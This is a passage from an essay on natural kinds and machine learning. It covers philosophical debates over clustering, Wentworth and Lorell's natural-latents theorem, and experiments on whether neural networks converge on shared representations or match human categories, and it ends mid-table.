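The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg replied that the algorithm contributes very little. Before it can run, somebody has to decide what counts as a separate object and how to measure the distance between objects. The program can find natural kinds only if those choices are good. He added that clustering has no clear criterion of success, unlike learning from labels, where people can count a program's errors and theorists can sometimes prove limits on how many it will make. He cited Kleinberg's theorem as a sign that no ideal clustering method exists.

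Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*, answered that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. Supervised learning also depends on people's prior choices, such as which errors to penalise, and nobody concludes that those algorithms do nothing. He pointed to stability and generalisation as signs of success. Groups are stable if they reappear when the analyst repeats the clustering on random samples of the data. They generalise if they also appear in new data, which an analyst can check by training a classifier on the original groups.

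These checks would expose many groups that came from noise, but they don't answer Sterkenburg's point about distances. In a large collection of jade, the grouping by colour and the grouping by mineral could both be stable and reappear in a new shipment. The checks also wouldn't expose "grue", just as testing a classifier on held-back emeralds doesn't.

A harder test, which also suits Magnus's version of natural kinds, is which grouping better predicts properties that the program never received. Grouping by mineral would predict crystal structure and grouping by colour would not, but colour might predict sale prices better. Distances determine which groups a program finds, as Sterkenburg says, but people can test afterwards whether the distances they chose suit a given purpose.

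Watson restated his claim to say that clustering is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds". Mollema thinks the qualifier "or something very much like them" lets almost any mental process count as support for the claim. He also doubts that ordinary words match natural kinds so neatly, since people call many liquids "water" that contain much besides H₂O. But he considers Sterkenburg too severe, because an imperfect method can still help scientists get closer to the right grouping. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short post from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, suggests more modestly that algorithms construct clusters and people then decide whether these correspond to kinds. Damour's separation of jadeite from nephrite also counts against the claim that clustering is essential, unless a chemist comparing the composition of stones is already doing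 something very much like clustering.

Watson also answered the worry that any grouping can be justified. An analyst could in principle invent a distance measure that produces whatever groups she likes, but in practice analysts use a few simple, familiar measures, and colleagues would be suspicious of a bizarre one. This is true, and it amounts to saying that some measures have become entrenched, in Goodman's sense.

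### What researchers mean by a true cluster

The statistician Christian Hennig finds that researchers who recommend a new clustering method often claim it recovers the "true" clusters without defining them, and he thinks this causes much of the confusion. Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters count as true depends on what the researchers want them for. He distinguishes realist aims, such as finding the species in a set of specimens, from constructive aims, such as dividing a database so that searches run faster. Someone with a constructive aim doesn't need to believe that the groups differ in any deep way.

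A researcher who wants to find natural kinds also has to make decisions. A biologist may define a species by whether animals can interbreed but have only genetic data, so she has to use what she knows about inheritance to decide what pattern a species should leave in the genes. Two populations separated by a mountain range may rarely interbreed and so be less alike than she would expect of a single species. Subspecies and families may form clusters too, so she has to decide which level she is looking for. These decisions rule out some methods. K-means, for example, penalises large distances within a group, so it would tend to split a widespread and varied species.

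Real categories may also leave no clusters in a given set of data. Hennig's example is an attitude survey in which men and women answer in much the same way. No method could recover the real distinction between them from those answers.

Hennig calls himself a constructivist. He thinks people make categories through observation and communication, and he agrees with Goodman that the word "natural" is unhelpful if it gives some categories special authority. But he also follows the philosopher Hasok Chang, who takes reality to be whatever doesn't depend on what we want. On this view, people sometimes find that they can't avoid a distinction however they approach the subject, and Hennig thinks this experience is the valuable part of talk about natural kinds. He wants scientific observation to guide classification, and researchers to agree that a classification is legitimate and useful without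 having to agree that it is the only one.

His proposal resembles Reynolds's rule that researchers must declare a target before they see the results. If the team sorting jade says in advance that it wants groups that differ in mineral composition, a program that sorts the stones into green and white has failed, even if those groups are stable. Nobody can tell whether the program has failed if the team says only that it wants the true clusters.

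### When two vocabularies must share a concept

The results so far concern one person or program facing a set of data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities. They give a condition under which one observer can be sure that the other's explanation contains her own, and prove that no weaker condition would do.

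A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Alice and Bob, who may be two people or a person and an AI system, each have a model of the same two observable things, X and Y. Each model has its own latent variable, and the proof depends on two properties that such a variable can have.

A variable mediates between X and Y if, once we know its value, learning X gives us no more information about Y. For example, if a die may be loaded, a long run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence about the loading. Once we know exactly how the die is loaded, earlier rolls don't help us predict later ones, so the loading mediates between them.

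A variable is redundant if X alone and Y alone are each enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a person can tell from any one of many small patches.

They call a variable with both properties a natural latent. In a container of gas that has settled down, temperature comes very close to being one. Two small regions some distance apart each contain an enormous number of molecules, so we can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, which makes it redundant. Temperature also mediates, because once we know it, we can learn practically nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other. Chaotic motion has wiped out any other connection between them.

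The main theorem is that any variable M that mediates between X and Y determines every redundant variable R. M mediates if X and Y are independent once we know M, and R is redundant if we can work it out from X alone and also from Y alone. Once we know M, the result we get from X is independent of the result we get from Y, because X and Y are themselves independent. But the two results always match, and independent results can always match only if they never vary. R therefore has only one possible value once we know M, which means that M determines R.

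Now suppose that Alice's variable is a natural latent. Bob's variable mediates between X and Y, because his model has to explain how they are connected. Alice's variable is redundant, so someone who knew the value of Bob's could in principle calculate the value of hers, whatever concepts Bob uses. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, his can be calculated from hers too.

Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers only if hers is redundant, meaning that she can work it out from X alone and from Y alone. Bob might use X itself as his variable. This counts as mediating, because once he knows X, learning X again tells him nothing about Y. His variable then determines Alice's only if she can work hers out from X. He could equally have used Y, so she must also be able to work hers out from Y.

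The theorem allows for the approximations found in real cases. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. (Wentworth and Lorell use the median of the flips, which is equivalent.) The two batches will nearly always agree on the winning side, so that side is close to redundant. They may disagree if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has about a 6 per cent chance of happening. On average, someone who has seen one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem it should almost determine the winning side, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining according to the proof.

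The winning side is redundant but does not mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads and 100 tails, Carol should expect roughly 900 heads in the second, which she could not predict from knowing only that heads won. The bias comes closer to having both properties, since each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

If X and Y are the two halves of a sawn jadeite stone, either half is enough to identify the mineral, so the category "jadeite" is redundant. It doesn't mediate, because the halves also share traces of iron or chromium that vary from one piece of jadeite to another. A natural latent for the two halves would have to include those traces, so what Alice and Bob must have in common may be more specific than any category in the dictionary. If X and Y are instead two jadeite stones from distant mines, they share much less, and the mineral may account for nearly all of it.

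### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact natural latent must be something we can work out from either X or Y alone, and it must account for the whole connection between them. The heights of two sisters have no exact natural latent. They are connected, but no fact about one height lets us work out any fact about the other for certain, so nothing we could work out from either height alone can explain the connection.

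Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X and Y. For Wentworth and Lorell, these are usually parts of the world that are separate in space or time. Suppose a vet has heart and kidney measurements from forty wolves. If she divides them by animal into two groups of twenty, the two sides share information about wolves in general. If she puts all the hearts on one side and all the kidneys on the other, the sides also share information about individuals, such as each wolf's age, because an old wolf has both an old heart and old kidneys. The measurements are the same, but the natural latent, if there is one, will differ. The choice of division therefore partly determines the result, as the choice of distance does in clustering, although dividing the wolves into two groups of twenty leaves less room for invention than choosing a distance does.

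The guarantee also implies only that some calculation leads from Bob's variable to Alice's, not that anyone can find it or carry it out. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

Within these limits, the result is useful to scientists who worry that a later theory will discard their concepts. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new one explains the whole connection between them, any natural latent in the old theory can be calculated from the new one. Wentworth and Lorell also expect many minds to arrive at natural latents independently. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains the connection between the two parts, which makes it suitable for a system with little capacity. This is a conjecture about how systems learn, and experiments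 on separately trained networks can test it.

Even if many minds arrived at the same natural latents, realism about kinds would not follow. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives an anti-realist account on which natural latents could count as bottlenecks simply because they serve many different inquirers. A realist would answer that temperature was redundant because of a fact about the gas, not about the agents.

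The remaining assumption, which bears directly on the riddle, is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y. Suppose all the emeralds in a mine are the same colour, with green and blue equally likely before anyone digs. X is the colour of the stones people examine in 2029, and Y is the colour of those nobody examines until 2031. Alice's latent variable is the colour of the mine's stones, while Bob's is whether they are grue or bleen. If the stones examined in 2029 are green, Alice expects green ones in 2031 and Bob expects blue ones.

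Alice's variable is a natural latent in her model, since either batch reveals the colour, and once she knows it she can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. Bob's variable is a natural latent in his model for the same reasons, so being a natural latent doesn't distinguish green from grue. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on which observations a model makes likely, and the two models differ on this. Both give each batch even odds of being green before digging starts, but they disagree about how likely the batches' colours are in combination, so the theorem does not apply to them.

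The theorem does apply to a third observer, who has only the words "grue" and "bleen" but expects what Alice expects, so she would say that a mine with grue stones in 2029 will yield bleen ones in 2031. Her language looks as odd as Bob's, and the theorem guarantees a translation between it and Alice's. Goodman had already given that translation by defining each pair of colour words in terms of the other. His puzzle was about Bob, who makes a different prediction from the same evidence. The theorem does not cover Bob, because it assumes that observers make the same predictions.

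The assumption can still be reasonable. People who have compared thousands of pairs of gas samples will probably expect the same of the next pair. If they do, the theorem shows that they must share some concepts, whatever words they use. The failure of earlier bets like Bob's counts against him, but only through a further induction, as in Russell's case against "grue". The theorem gives Bob no reason to expect green stones in 2031, so he and Alice would have to settle that disagreement by some other argument or by waiting until 2031 to see the stones.

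## Experiments on whether different networks learn the same structure

Wentworth and Lorell expect many minds to arrive at the same natural latents independently. Researchers can look for something similar by training networks separately and comparing what they learn. If two networks with different designs and training data still group things in the same way, a realist about categories will say that the world explains the agreement. Similarly, two surveyors who have never met but draw the same coastline probably both mapped a real coast, though they might have copied the same older map. So researchers have to find out whether the networks really agree and what else they had in common that could explain it.

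### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the reality behind them.

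The individual numbers in one network's representation don't correspond to those in another's, so the team compared which items each network places close together. Each item was a photograph with a caption. They gave the photographs to an image network and the captions to a language network. For each item, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that were the same. The average of these shares is the neighbour overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2.

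| Item | Two nearest in the image network | Two nearest in the language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | coyote, dolphin | coyote, dolphin | 2 |
| coyote | wolf, dolphin | wolf, dolphin | 2 |
| dolphin | salmon, wolf | wolf, coyote | 1 |
| salmon | dolphin, kettle | dolphin, wolf | 1 |
| kettle | salmon, dolphin | wolf, coyote | 0 |

The networks share six neighbours out of a possible ten, so the overlap is 0.6.

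Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the image models about which items were close together. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the team left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

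"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and the paper suggests that larger ones do so more strongly.

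They added a proof for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Every kind of sensor records each event in its own way without losing any information. Two events *a* and *b* then occur close together equally often in photographs and in text. Some training methods teach a network to tell pairs that occur together from pairs that don't. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

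log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If thunder and lightning each occur in one of every 100 moments, and both occur in one of every 200, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. A network trained on sounds and a network trained on pictures would both learn this ratio.

Real photographs and captions do lose information. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises further doubts about this explanation. Events may occur together at different rates in different datasets. A representation also has at most a few thousand numbers per item, and nobody has shown that this is enough to reproduce the rates for billions of items. The proof covers one family of training methods, and it is less clear how it applies to language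 models.

### What chance alone produces

Two unrelated networks can share neighbours by chance. Each of an item's *k* neighbours in one network has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* neighbours in the other, where *n* is the number of items. In the example above, this baseline is 2/4, so the overlap of 0.6 is barely better than chance. The Wikipedia comparison used 1,024 items and *k* = 10, which makes the baseline 10/1,023, or about 0.01. An overlap of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times the baseline, although more than eight of an item's ten neighbours differ between the networks on average.

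Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derived this baseline and showed that other similarity measures have a much more serious problem. Many researchers use global measures, which compare the similarities among all the items at once. The chance score of one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends on a network's width, meaning how many numbers the network uses to represent each item.

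Suppose two unrelated networks have widths *d*₁ and *d*₂. A global measure in effect compares every number in one representation with every number in the other, which makes *d*₁ × *d*₂ comparisons. Each comparison yields a small correlation by chance, and the measure squares these correlations before adding them, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. The expected total is *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. With 1,024 items, this is about 10 if both networks have width 100, and over 15,000 if both have width 4,000. CKA then divides by a measure of each network's similarity to itself, but the chance score still grows roughly in proportion to width divided by *n*, so wider networks look more alike even if they have learned nothing in common.

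Depth, the number of layers in a network, causes a separate problem. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 scores produced by chance tends to be higher than the highest of 144. More capable models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects can look like convergence.

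Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, pairing each photograph with a random one. This leaves each network's representations unchanged but destroys any real connection between them. The team repeated the shuffle many times and found the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the scores so that this threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. If the threshold is 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. When they looked for the best match across layers, they also took the best match from each shuffle.

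They applied the correction to 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86, which fell to 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Results for video models were similar, although the smaller video models matched language models poorly whatever the size of the language model.

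The team concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations in his *Categories*. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that shared the whole arrangement would also share neighbours. The results don't prove that the overall arrangements differ, and the team points out that there is no true scale of similarity to check a score against.

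### Neighbours without distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores how far apart they are. Either difference could explain why neighbour overlap survived the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations.

You et al. needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the items. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and they counted how many of these each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairings shared more links than the shuffled baseline. Pairings with higher neighbour overlap also tended to share more links (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

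However, the tree partly reflects local structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. Part of the match with neighbour overlap is therefore built into the measure.

The team then also required the two networks to agree about the length of a shared link. A link whose lengths differed by a tenth kept 91 per cent of its weight under the loosest rule, 39 per cent under the next and almost nothing under the third. Under these three rules, average agreement on neighbours fell to 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 per cent of its original level, and agreement on the tree fell to 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 per cent. You and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter rule has to lower the scores, but it also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more. Under the strictest rule they tried,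 89.7 per cent of pairings still beat chance on neighbours but only 40.2 per cent did on the tree, so nearness makes some difference too.

Both teams therefore find that networks agree much more about which items are close than about how close they are. To explain this, Bangachev and colleagues propose that each object has a small set of attributes, the same for every network, and that a network represents the object roughly by adding up its attributes. Networks differ in how much weight they give each attribute. Suppose a wolf shares three attributes with a coyote, one with a salmon and none with a kettle. One network may give more weight to fur and another to having four legs, so they will disagree about distances. But unless one of them weights a single attribute overwhelmingly, both will put the wolf closest to the coyote and furthest from the kettle.

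To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 30 sets of network representations of captioned photographs. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each representation as a short list of active features, chosen here from 16,384. These lists usually matched better across networks than the original representations did, especially between images and text. This fits their proposal, although the largest models they tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

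Their proposal takes for granted which attributes count. By Watanabe's theorem, a wolf shares as many properties with a kettle as with a coyote if every possible property counts equally. Networks that place the same items close together must therefore weight properties in similar ways, and the experiments don't show whether this weighting comes from the world, from people or from the networks' design.

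### From neighbours to categories

Two networks can share neighbours without sharing categories. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in the CIFAR-10 photographs, and others from language models. All roughly matched the arrangement that describes human colour vision. In such an arrangement, green shades gradually into blue, so two networks could have the same neighbours for every colour without any boundary between the two. The chemical elements, by contrast, have sharp boundaries. Neighbour overlap doesn't distinguish these cases, because it uses the same number of neighbours for every item, whether the item belongs to a tight group or to a smooth range.

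A researcher could look for boundaries by clustering the representations, but then distances matter again, and two networks with the same spanning tree can produce different groups. Suppose that, for four animals from the table, both trees link wolf to coyote, wolf to dolphin and dolphin to salmon. Single linkage, set to find two groups, in effect cuts the longest link. If the image network's longest link is from wolf to dolphin, the dolphin is grouped with the salmon. If the language network's longest link is from dolphin to salmon, the dolphin is grouped with the wolf and coyote.

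Networks can still share enough structure to match up categories that people have already chosen. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues built a classifier by matching the internal arrangement of an image model to that of a language model, without giving it any photographs paired with words. It classified 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. People had supplied the ten classes, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks would have found those classes themselves. It does show that the classes are related to one another in similar ways in pictures and in text, which would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary.

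### People as the common cause

Language models learn from what people write. Image models learn from photographs, which people take of things that interest them and that they usually have names for. If people habitually group wolves with coyotes in what they write and photograph, two networks could agree because both learned the grouping from human practice, rather than because each found it independently in nature.

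Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure, but they reject the Platonic explanation. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. There are no dragons to cause this agreement, so it must come from stories and pictures that people made. Networks trained on human reports could also agree about where to place words that describe how things affect people, such as "hot", even though the same water can feel hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one.

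Ramidi and Scharp separate claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflated. Evidence that networks share structure doesn't establish that they are becoming more alike over time, or that the structure they share is accurate. Even an accurate structure might not be the fundamental structure of reality.

Huh and colleagues could reply that they allow an "event" to be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, so stories about dragons would be part of the reality that the networks model. But every other human habit of classification would then be part of it too, and convergence between networks would no longer be a reason to judge category systems by natural kinds rather than by human practice.

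Several findings fit both explanations. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, language models agreed better with image models. The extra detail could have supplied more information about the scene or more of the describer's way of dividing it up. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more closely about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to sampling error, which shrinks as a model sees more examples, and agreement did grow with word frequency at about the rate statistics predicts. But sampling error shrinks in the same way whether a model is estimating a fact about wolves or a fact about how people use the word "wolf". Closer agreement about frequently used words is also consistent with Goodman's account of entrenchment, though he distinguished entrenchment from frequent use.

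Other findings count against the simplest human explanation, that networks agree because people gave them the same labels. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Luo and colleagues found that image models trained without labels matched representations of words better than those trained on labels. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a family of image models first trained on images paired with text, agreed with language models better than the other image models did. That agreement fell after further training on the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by people. So training on paired text seems to increase agreement with language models, but training on a fixed list of labels can reduce it.

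Even a network trained without labels depends on which photographs people choose and what information they choose to record. A photograph of an emerald doesn't show whether anyone examined the stone before *t*, so a network that receives only photographs can't use that date to distinguish green stones from grue ones. If all such networks group emeralds by colour, this isn't evidence against "grue", because the engineers excluded that category when they chose the input.

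More generally, networks might converge because their builders have similar aims and equipment. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

### Data that people did less to select

The best way to distinguish the two explanations would be to train networks on data that reflects the world but not how people classify it. Existing experiments do this only partly.

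Ramidi and Scharp's survey describes a study by Murugaboopathy and colleagues that compared representations of satellite pictures of neighbourhoods with representations of descriptions that a language model wrote from memory. A satellite records whatever is below it, whether or not people find it interesting. After the researchers fitted a mapping between the two sets of representations, the median similarity was about 0.60. But the researchers chose the places, and the descriptions came from a model trained on human writing. A fitted mapping can also produce matches by chance, and the survey reports no shuffled baseline for this result.

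The survey also includes a study in which Cichy and colleagues recorded brain responses to the same 92 pictures of objects in people and macaques, and found similar patterns. Language can't be the whole cause, because macaques don't have it, but the two species' closely related visual systems could explain the similarity. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, matched response patterns between people who had seen different photographs, but a shared visual system could explain that too.

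In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They used five simulated environments, with tasks such as finding a way through a maze, pushing an object and handling rope, and gave the models no captions or category labels. Each model received its view of the environment through one of several pretrained image networks, which the team left unchanged.

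The parts of the models that make the predictions could have been similar simply because the models' image networks already were. To check, Li and colleagues measured neighbour overlap at several stages. The overlap usually fell early in training, below the level found in the image networks, and then often rose again as the models learned to predict. This suggests that learning to predict the same environment made the models more alike. The environment seems to have been a common cause, as a realist would expect.

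The experiments still involved human choices. The ready-made image networks had learned from photographs, programmers had designed the environments, and the predicting parts all had the same architecture. Models that used a ResNet, an older type of image network, remained different from the rest throughout.

A sharper test would use a case such as jade, where human practice and natural structure group things differently. One pair of networks could learn from dealers' photographs and sales descriptions, and another pair from density measurements and X-ray data on the same stones. If the first two networks both grouped jadeite with nephrite and the second two both separated them, the difference between the pairs would show that their groupings depended on the training data. Agreement within either pair would not show which grouping was the natural one.

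### Whether agreement shows what a network represents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between networks can't establish what either network represents. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, which would make her response to the horse a mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a horse in bad light, and then she has made no mistake. The correlation between the state and its causes is consistent with both possibilities.

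This resembles Dorst's objection to entrenchment, that past uses of "green" fit both green and grue. A second network with the same pattern of responses would not help, because it could share the mistake or the odd category. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it and how that contributes to success or failure. They accept the modest claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, but deny that evidence of alignment supports a conclusion about the structure of reality.

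The best reply uses experiments on function, some of which researchers have already run. In model stitching, they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter. If the combined network works, the later layers can use what the other network's early layers produce. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who stitched together an image network trained on ImageNet and another trained on pictures of places. Li and colleagues stitched together their world models, and several pairs of good models could still plan successfully.

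Stitching is better evidence than neighbour overlap because planning can fail. If a model treats a wall as a gap, its plan will not get through the maze, whatever anyone calls the wall. This gives some basis for saying the model has made a mistake. The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues trained the adapters for stitching, and an adapter might account for some of the planning success.

Models can also succeed without sharing a single structure. In the maze, the model with the ResNet reached its goal in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more often than three models with larger versions of the image network DINOv2 (72 to 74 per cent). Yet its neighbours matched the reference model's less well than any other model's did. A realist like Dupré can accept this result, because he expects several ways of dividing the world to work. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that sufficiently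 good networks will all arrive at the same one.

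## Experiments that compare networks with people

If networks agree with one another because they all learned from human practice, they should also sort things much as people do. Researchers can test this against the human judgements about everyday categories that psychologists have collected since the 1970s. An engineer who judges categories by their fit with practice can treat the comparison as almost a direct test of quality. A realist will treat it as indirect evidence, because people can be wrong about what belongs together.

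### Robins, penguins and typicality

People treat some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Most think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality. Eleanor Rosch measured it in the 1970s by asking people to rate examples. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that category membership can also be a matter of degree.

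*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined data from three of these studies into a collection of 1,049 items in 34 categories and compared it with the representations in more than 40 language models. The study had to leave out closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders can't inspect their representations.

To test membership, the team used k-means to sort each model's representations of the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match between the groups and the human categories on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Every model scored above chance, with scores of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as high as or higher than the scores of models a hundred times its size.

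The exact figures are less certain than the general finding. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, which represents a word without any context. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where none of the input-layer scores listed for single models and datasets is above 0.30.

To test typicality, the team measured how close each item was to its category's name and compared that order with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same. BERT-large scored between 0.25 and 0.38, depending on the dataset, and most of the newer models that predict the next word scored below 0.15. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, did better than either, at 0.35 to 0.44. So a model can put robins and penguins in the same group without placing robins closer to "bird" than penguins are.

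Researchers can also test what a model has learned about typicality by asking it for ratings, instead of measuring distances between its representations. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings and found a much closer match with people, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. The weak correlations may therefore reflect the team's choice of measure as well as what the models had learned.

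### Whose arrangement makes human categories "suboptimal"

Shani and colleagues also asked how well categories balance compression against meaning. A word like "bird" saves effort because it covers thousands of species, but a category that is too broad loses the differences between its members. Their score adds a penalty for poor compression to a penalty for lost meaning, so a lower score is better.

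The first penalty is for complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. If eight items are all in one group, the category gives no information. Two groups of four give one bit, and eight groups of one give three. This penalty discourages giving every item its own category, whereas nothing discouraged the sailors in the sea animal example from giving each of the hundred animals its own name. The second penalty is for spread, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group.

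By this score, the groups that k-means found in the models' representations scored better than the human categories for every number of groups the team tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep statistically "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and help them reason flexibly.

But calculating spread requires a position for every item, and the human data contain only categories and ratings. The paper's formulas use positions from the models. K-means searches for the groups with the least spread in those same positions, so it has a large advantage over categories that people formed without seeing those positions.

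Suppose a model arranges six animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the flying fish at 3, the penguin at 7, the salmon at 8 and the trout at 9. K-means will group the flying fish with the robin and sparrow, and the penguin with the salmon and trout. People group the three birds together and the three fish together. Now suppose a person's sense of similarity puts the penguin at 3 and the flying fish at 7, and leaves the others where they were.

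| Grouping | Spread in the model's arrangement | Spread in the person's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's groups | 0.67 | 6.89 |
| Birds and fish | 6.89 | 0.67 |

Both groupings have a complexity of one bit, so which is better depends on their spread, and that depends on whose arrangement we use. "Suboptimal" therefore means that human categories follow a model's arrangement less closely than groups fitted to that arrangement do. To show that people's categories are inefficient by a standard other than the model's, researchers would have to measure spread in human similarity judgements or in properties of the animals themselves.

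The team's own results also give reason for caution about the score. Across 13 models, it did not reliably correlate with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (the correlation was −0.20, well within what chance could produce). Shani and colleagues describe their measures as "one lens among many".

Even the stronger result, on membership, concerns human practice more than nature, because the human categories include furniture and clothing, which few realists would call natural kinds. The ratings are also about fifty years old, so they are a slightly dated record of that practice.

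### Kinds of dog and kinds of orchid

To study narrower categories, Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and pasta. They gave the same task to eight open models, two of which had also been trained on images. They ranked the answers by availability, meaning how readily people or models produced them.

The best model, Nemo-12B, matched people's most available example for 25 per cent of the concepts and shared 24 per cent of their top five. For dogs, the Italians' top five were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, Chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo-12B's list had the beagle and Siberian husky in place of the dachshund and Chihuahua. This is a difference in which breeds come up first, not a mistake about dogs. The 24 per cent overlap is also hard to judge without knowing how closely one group of Italians would match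 another.

Other differences were mistakes. About 18 per cent of the examples from Llama-3.1-70B, the most reliable model in this respect, never occurred in a large collection of Italian text. Some seemed to extend the pattern of a real name, as when the model went from the Douglas fir to a "red fir of California". But the same model listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italians named only five. The extra orchids count as a mismatch if ordinary speakers set the standard, though an orchid grower would call them an improvement.

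Pedrotti and colleagues also gave the models people's examples and asked for the category. The models picked the right one of 187 everyday concepts 84 to 98 per cent of the time, but the right one of 12 broad categories, such as plants or vehicles, only 38 to 64 per cent of the time. The wording explains part of this gap, since *abete di Natale* (Christmas tree) contains the word for fir but not the word for plant. Still, a model that agrees with people about everyday concepts may not agree with them about broader categories.

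### Training networks to judge similarity as people do

Vision models have a similar weakness. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that these models capture the similarities people see between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, much better than broader similarities, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

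The team tried to correct this using 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They used these answers to adjust a large vision model so that its choices, and its uncertainty about them, were more like people's. They then used the adjusted model to pick the odd one out in ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs, far more than they could have shown to people, and trained other vision models to give the same answers.

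They then tested these models against a new set of human answers. The table gives the percentage of cases where a model picked the same odd one out as most people did. Random guessing would score 33.

| What the pictures differed in | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
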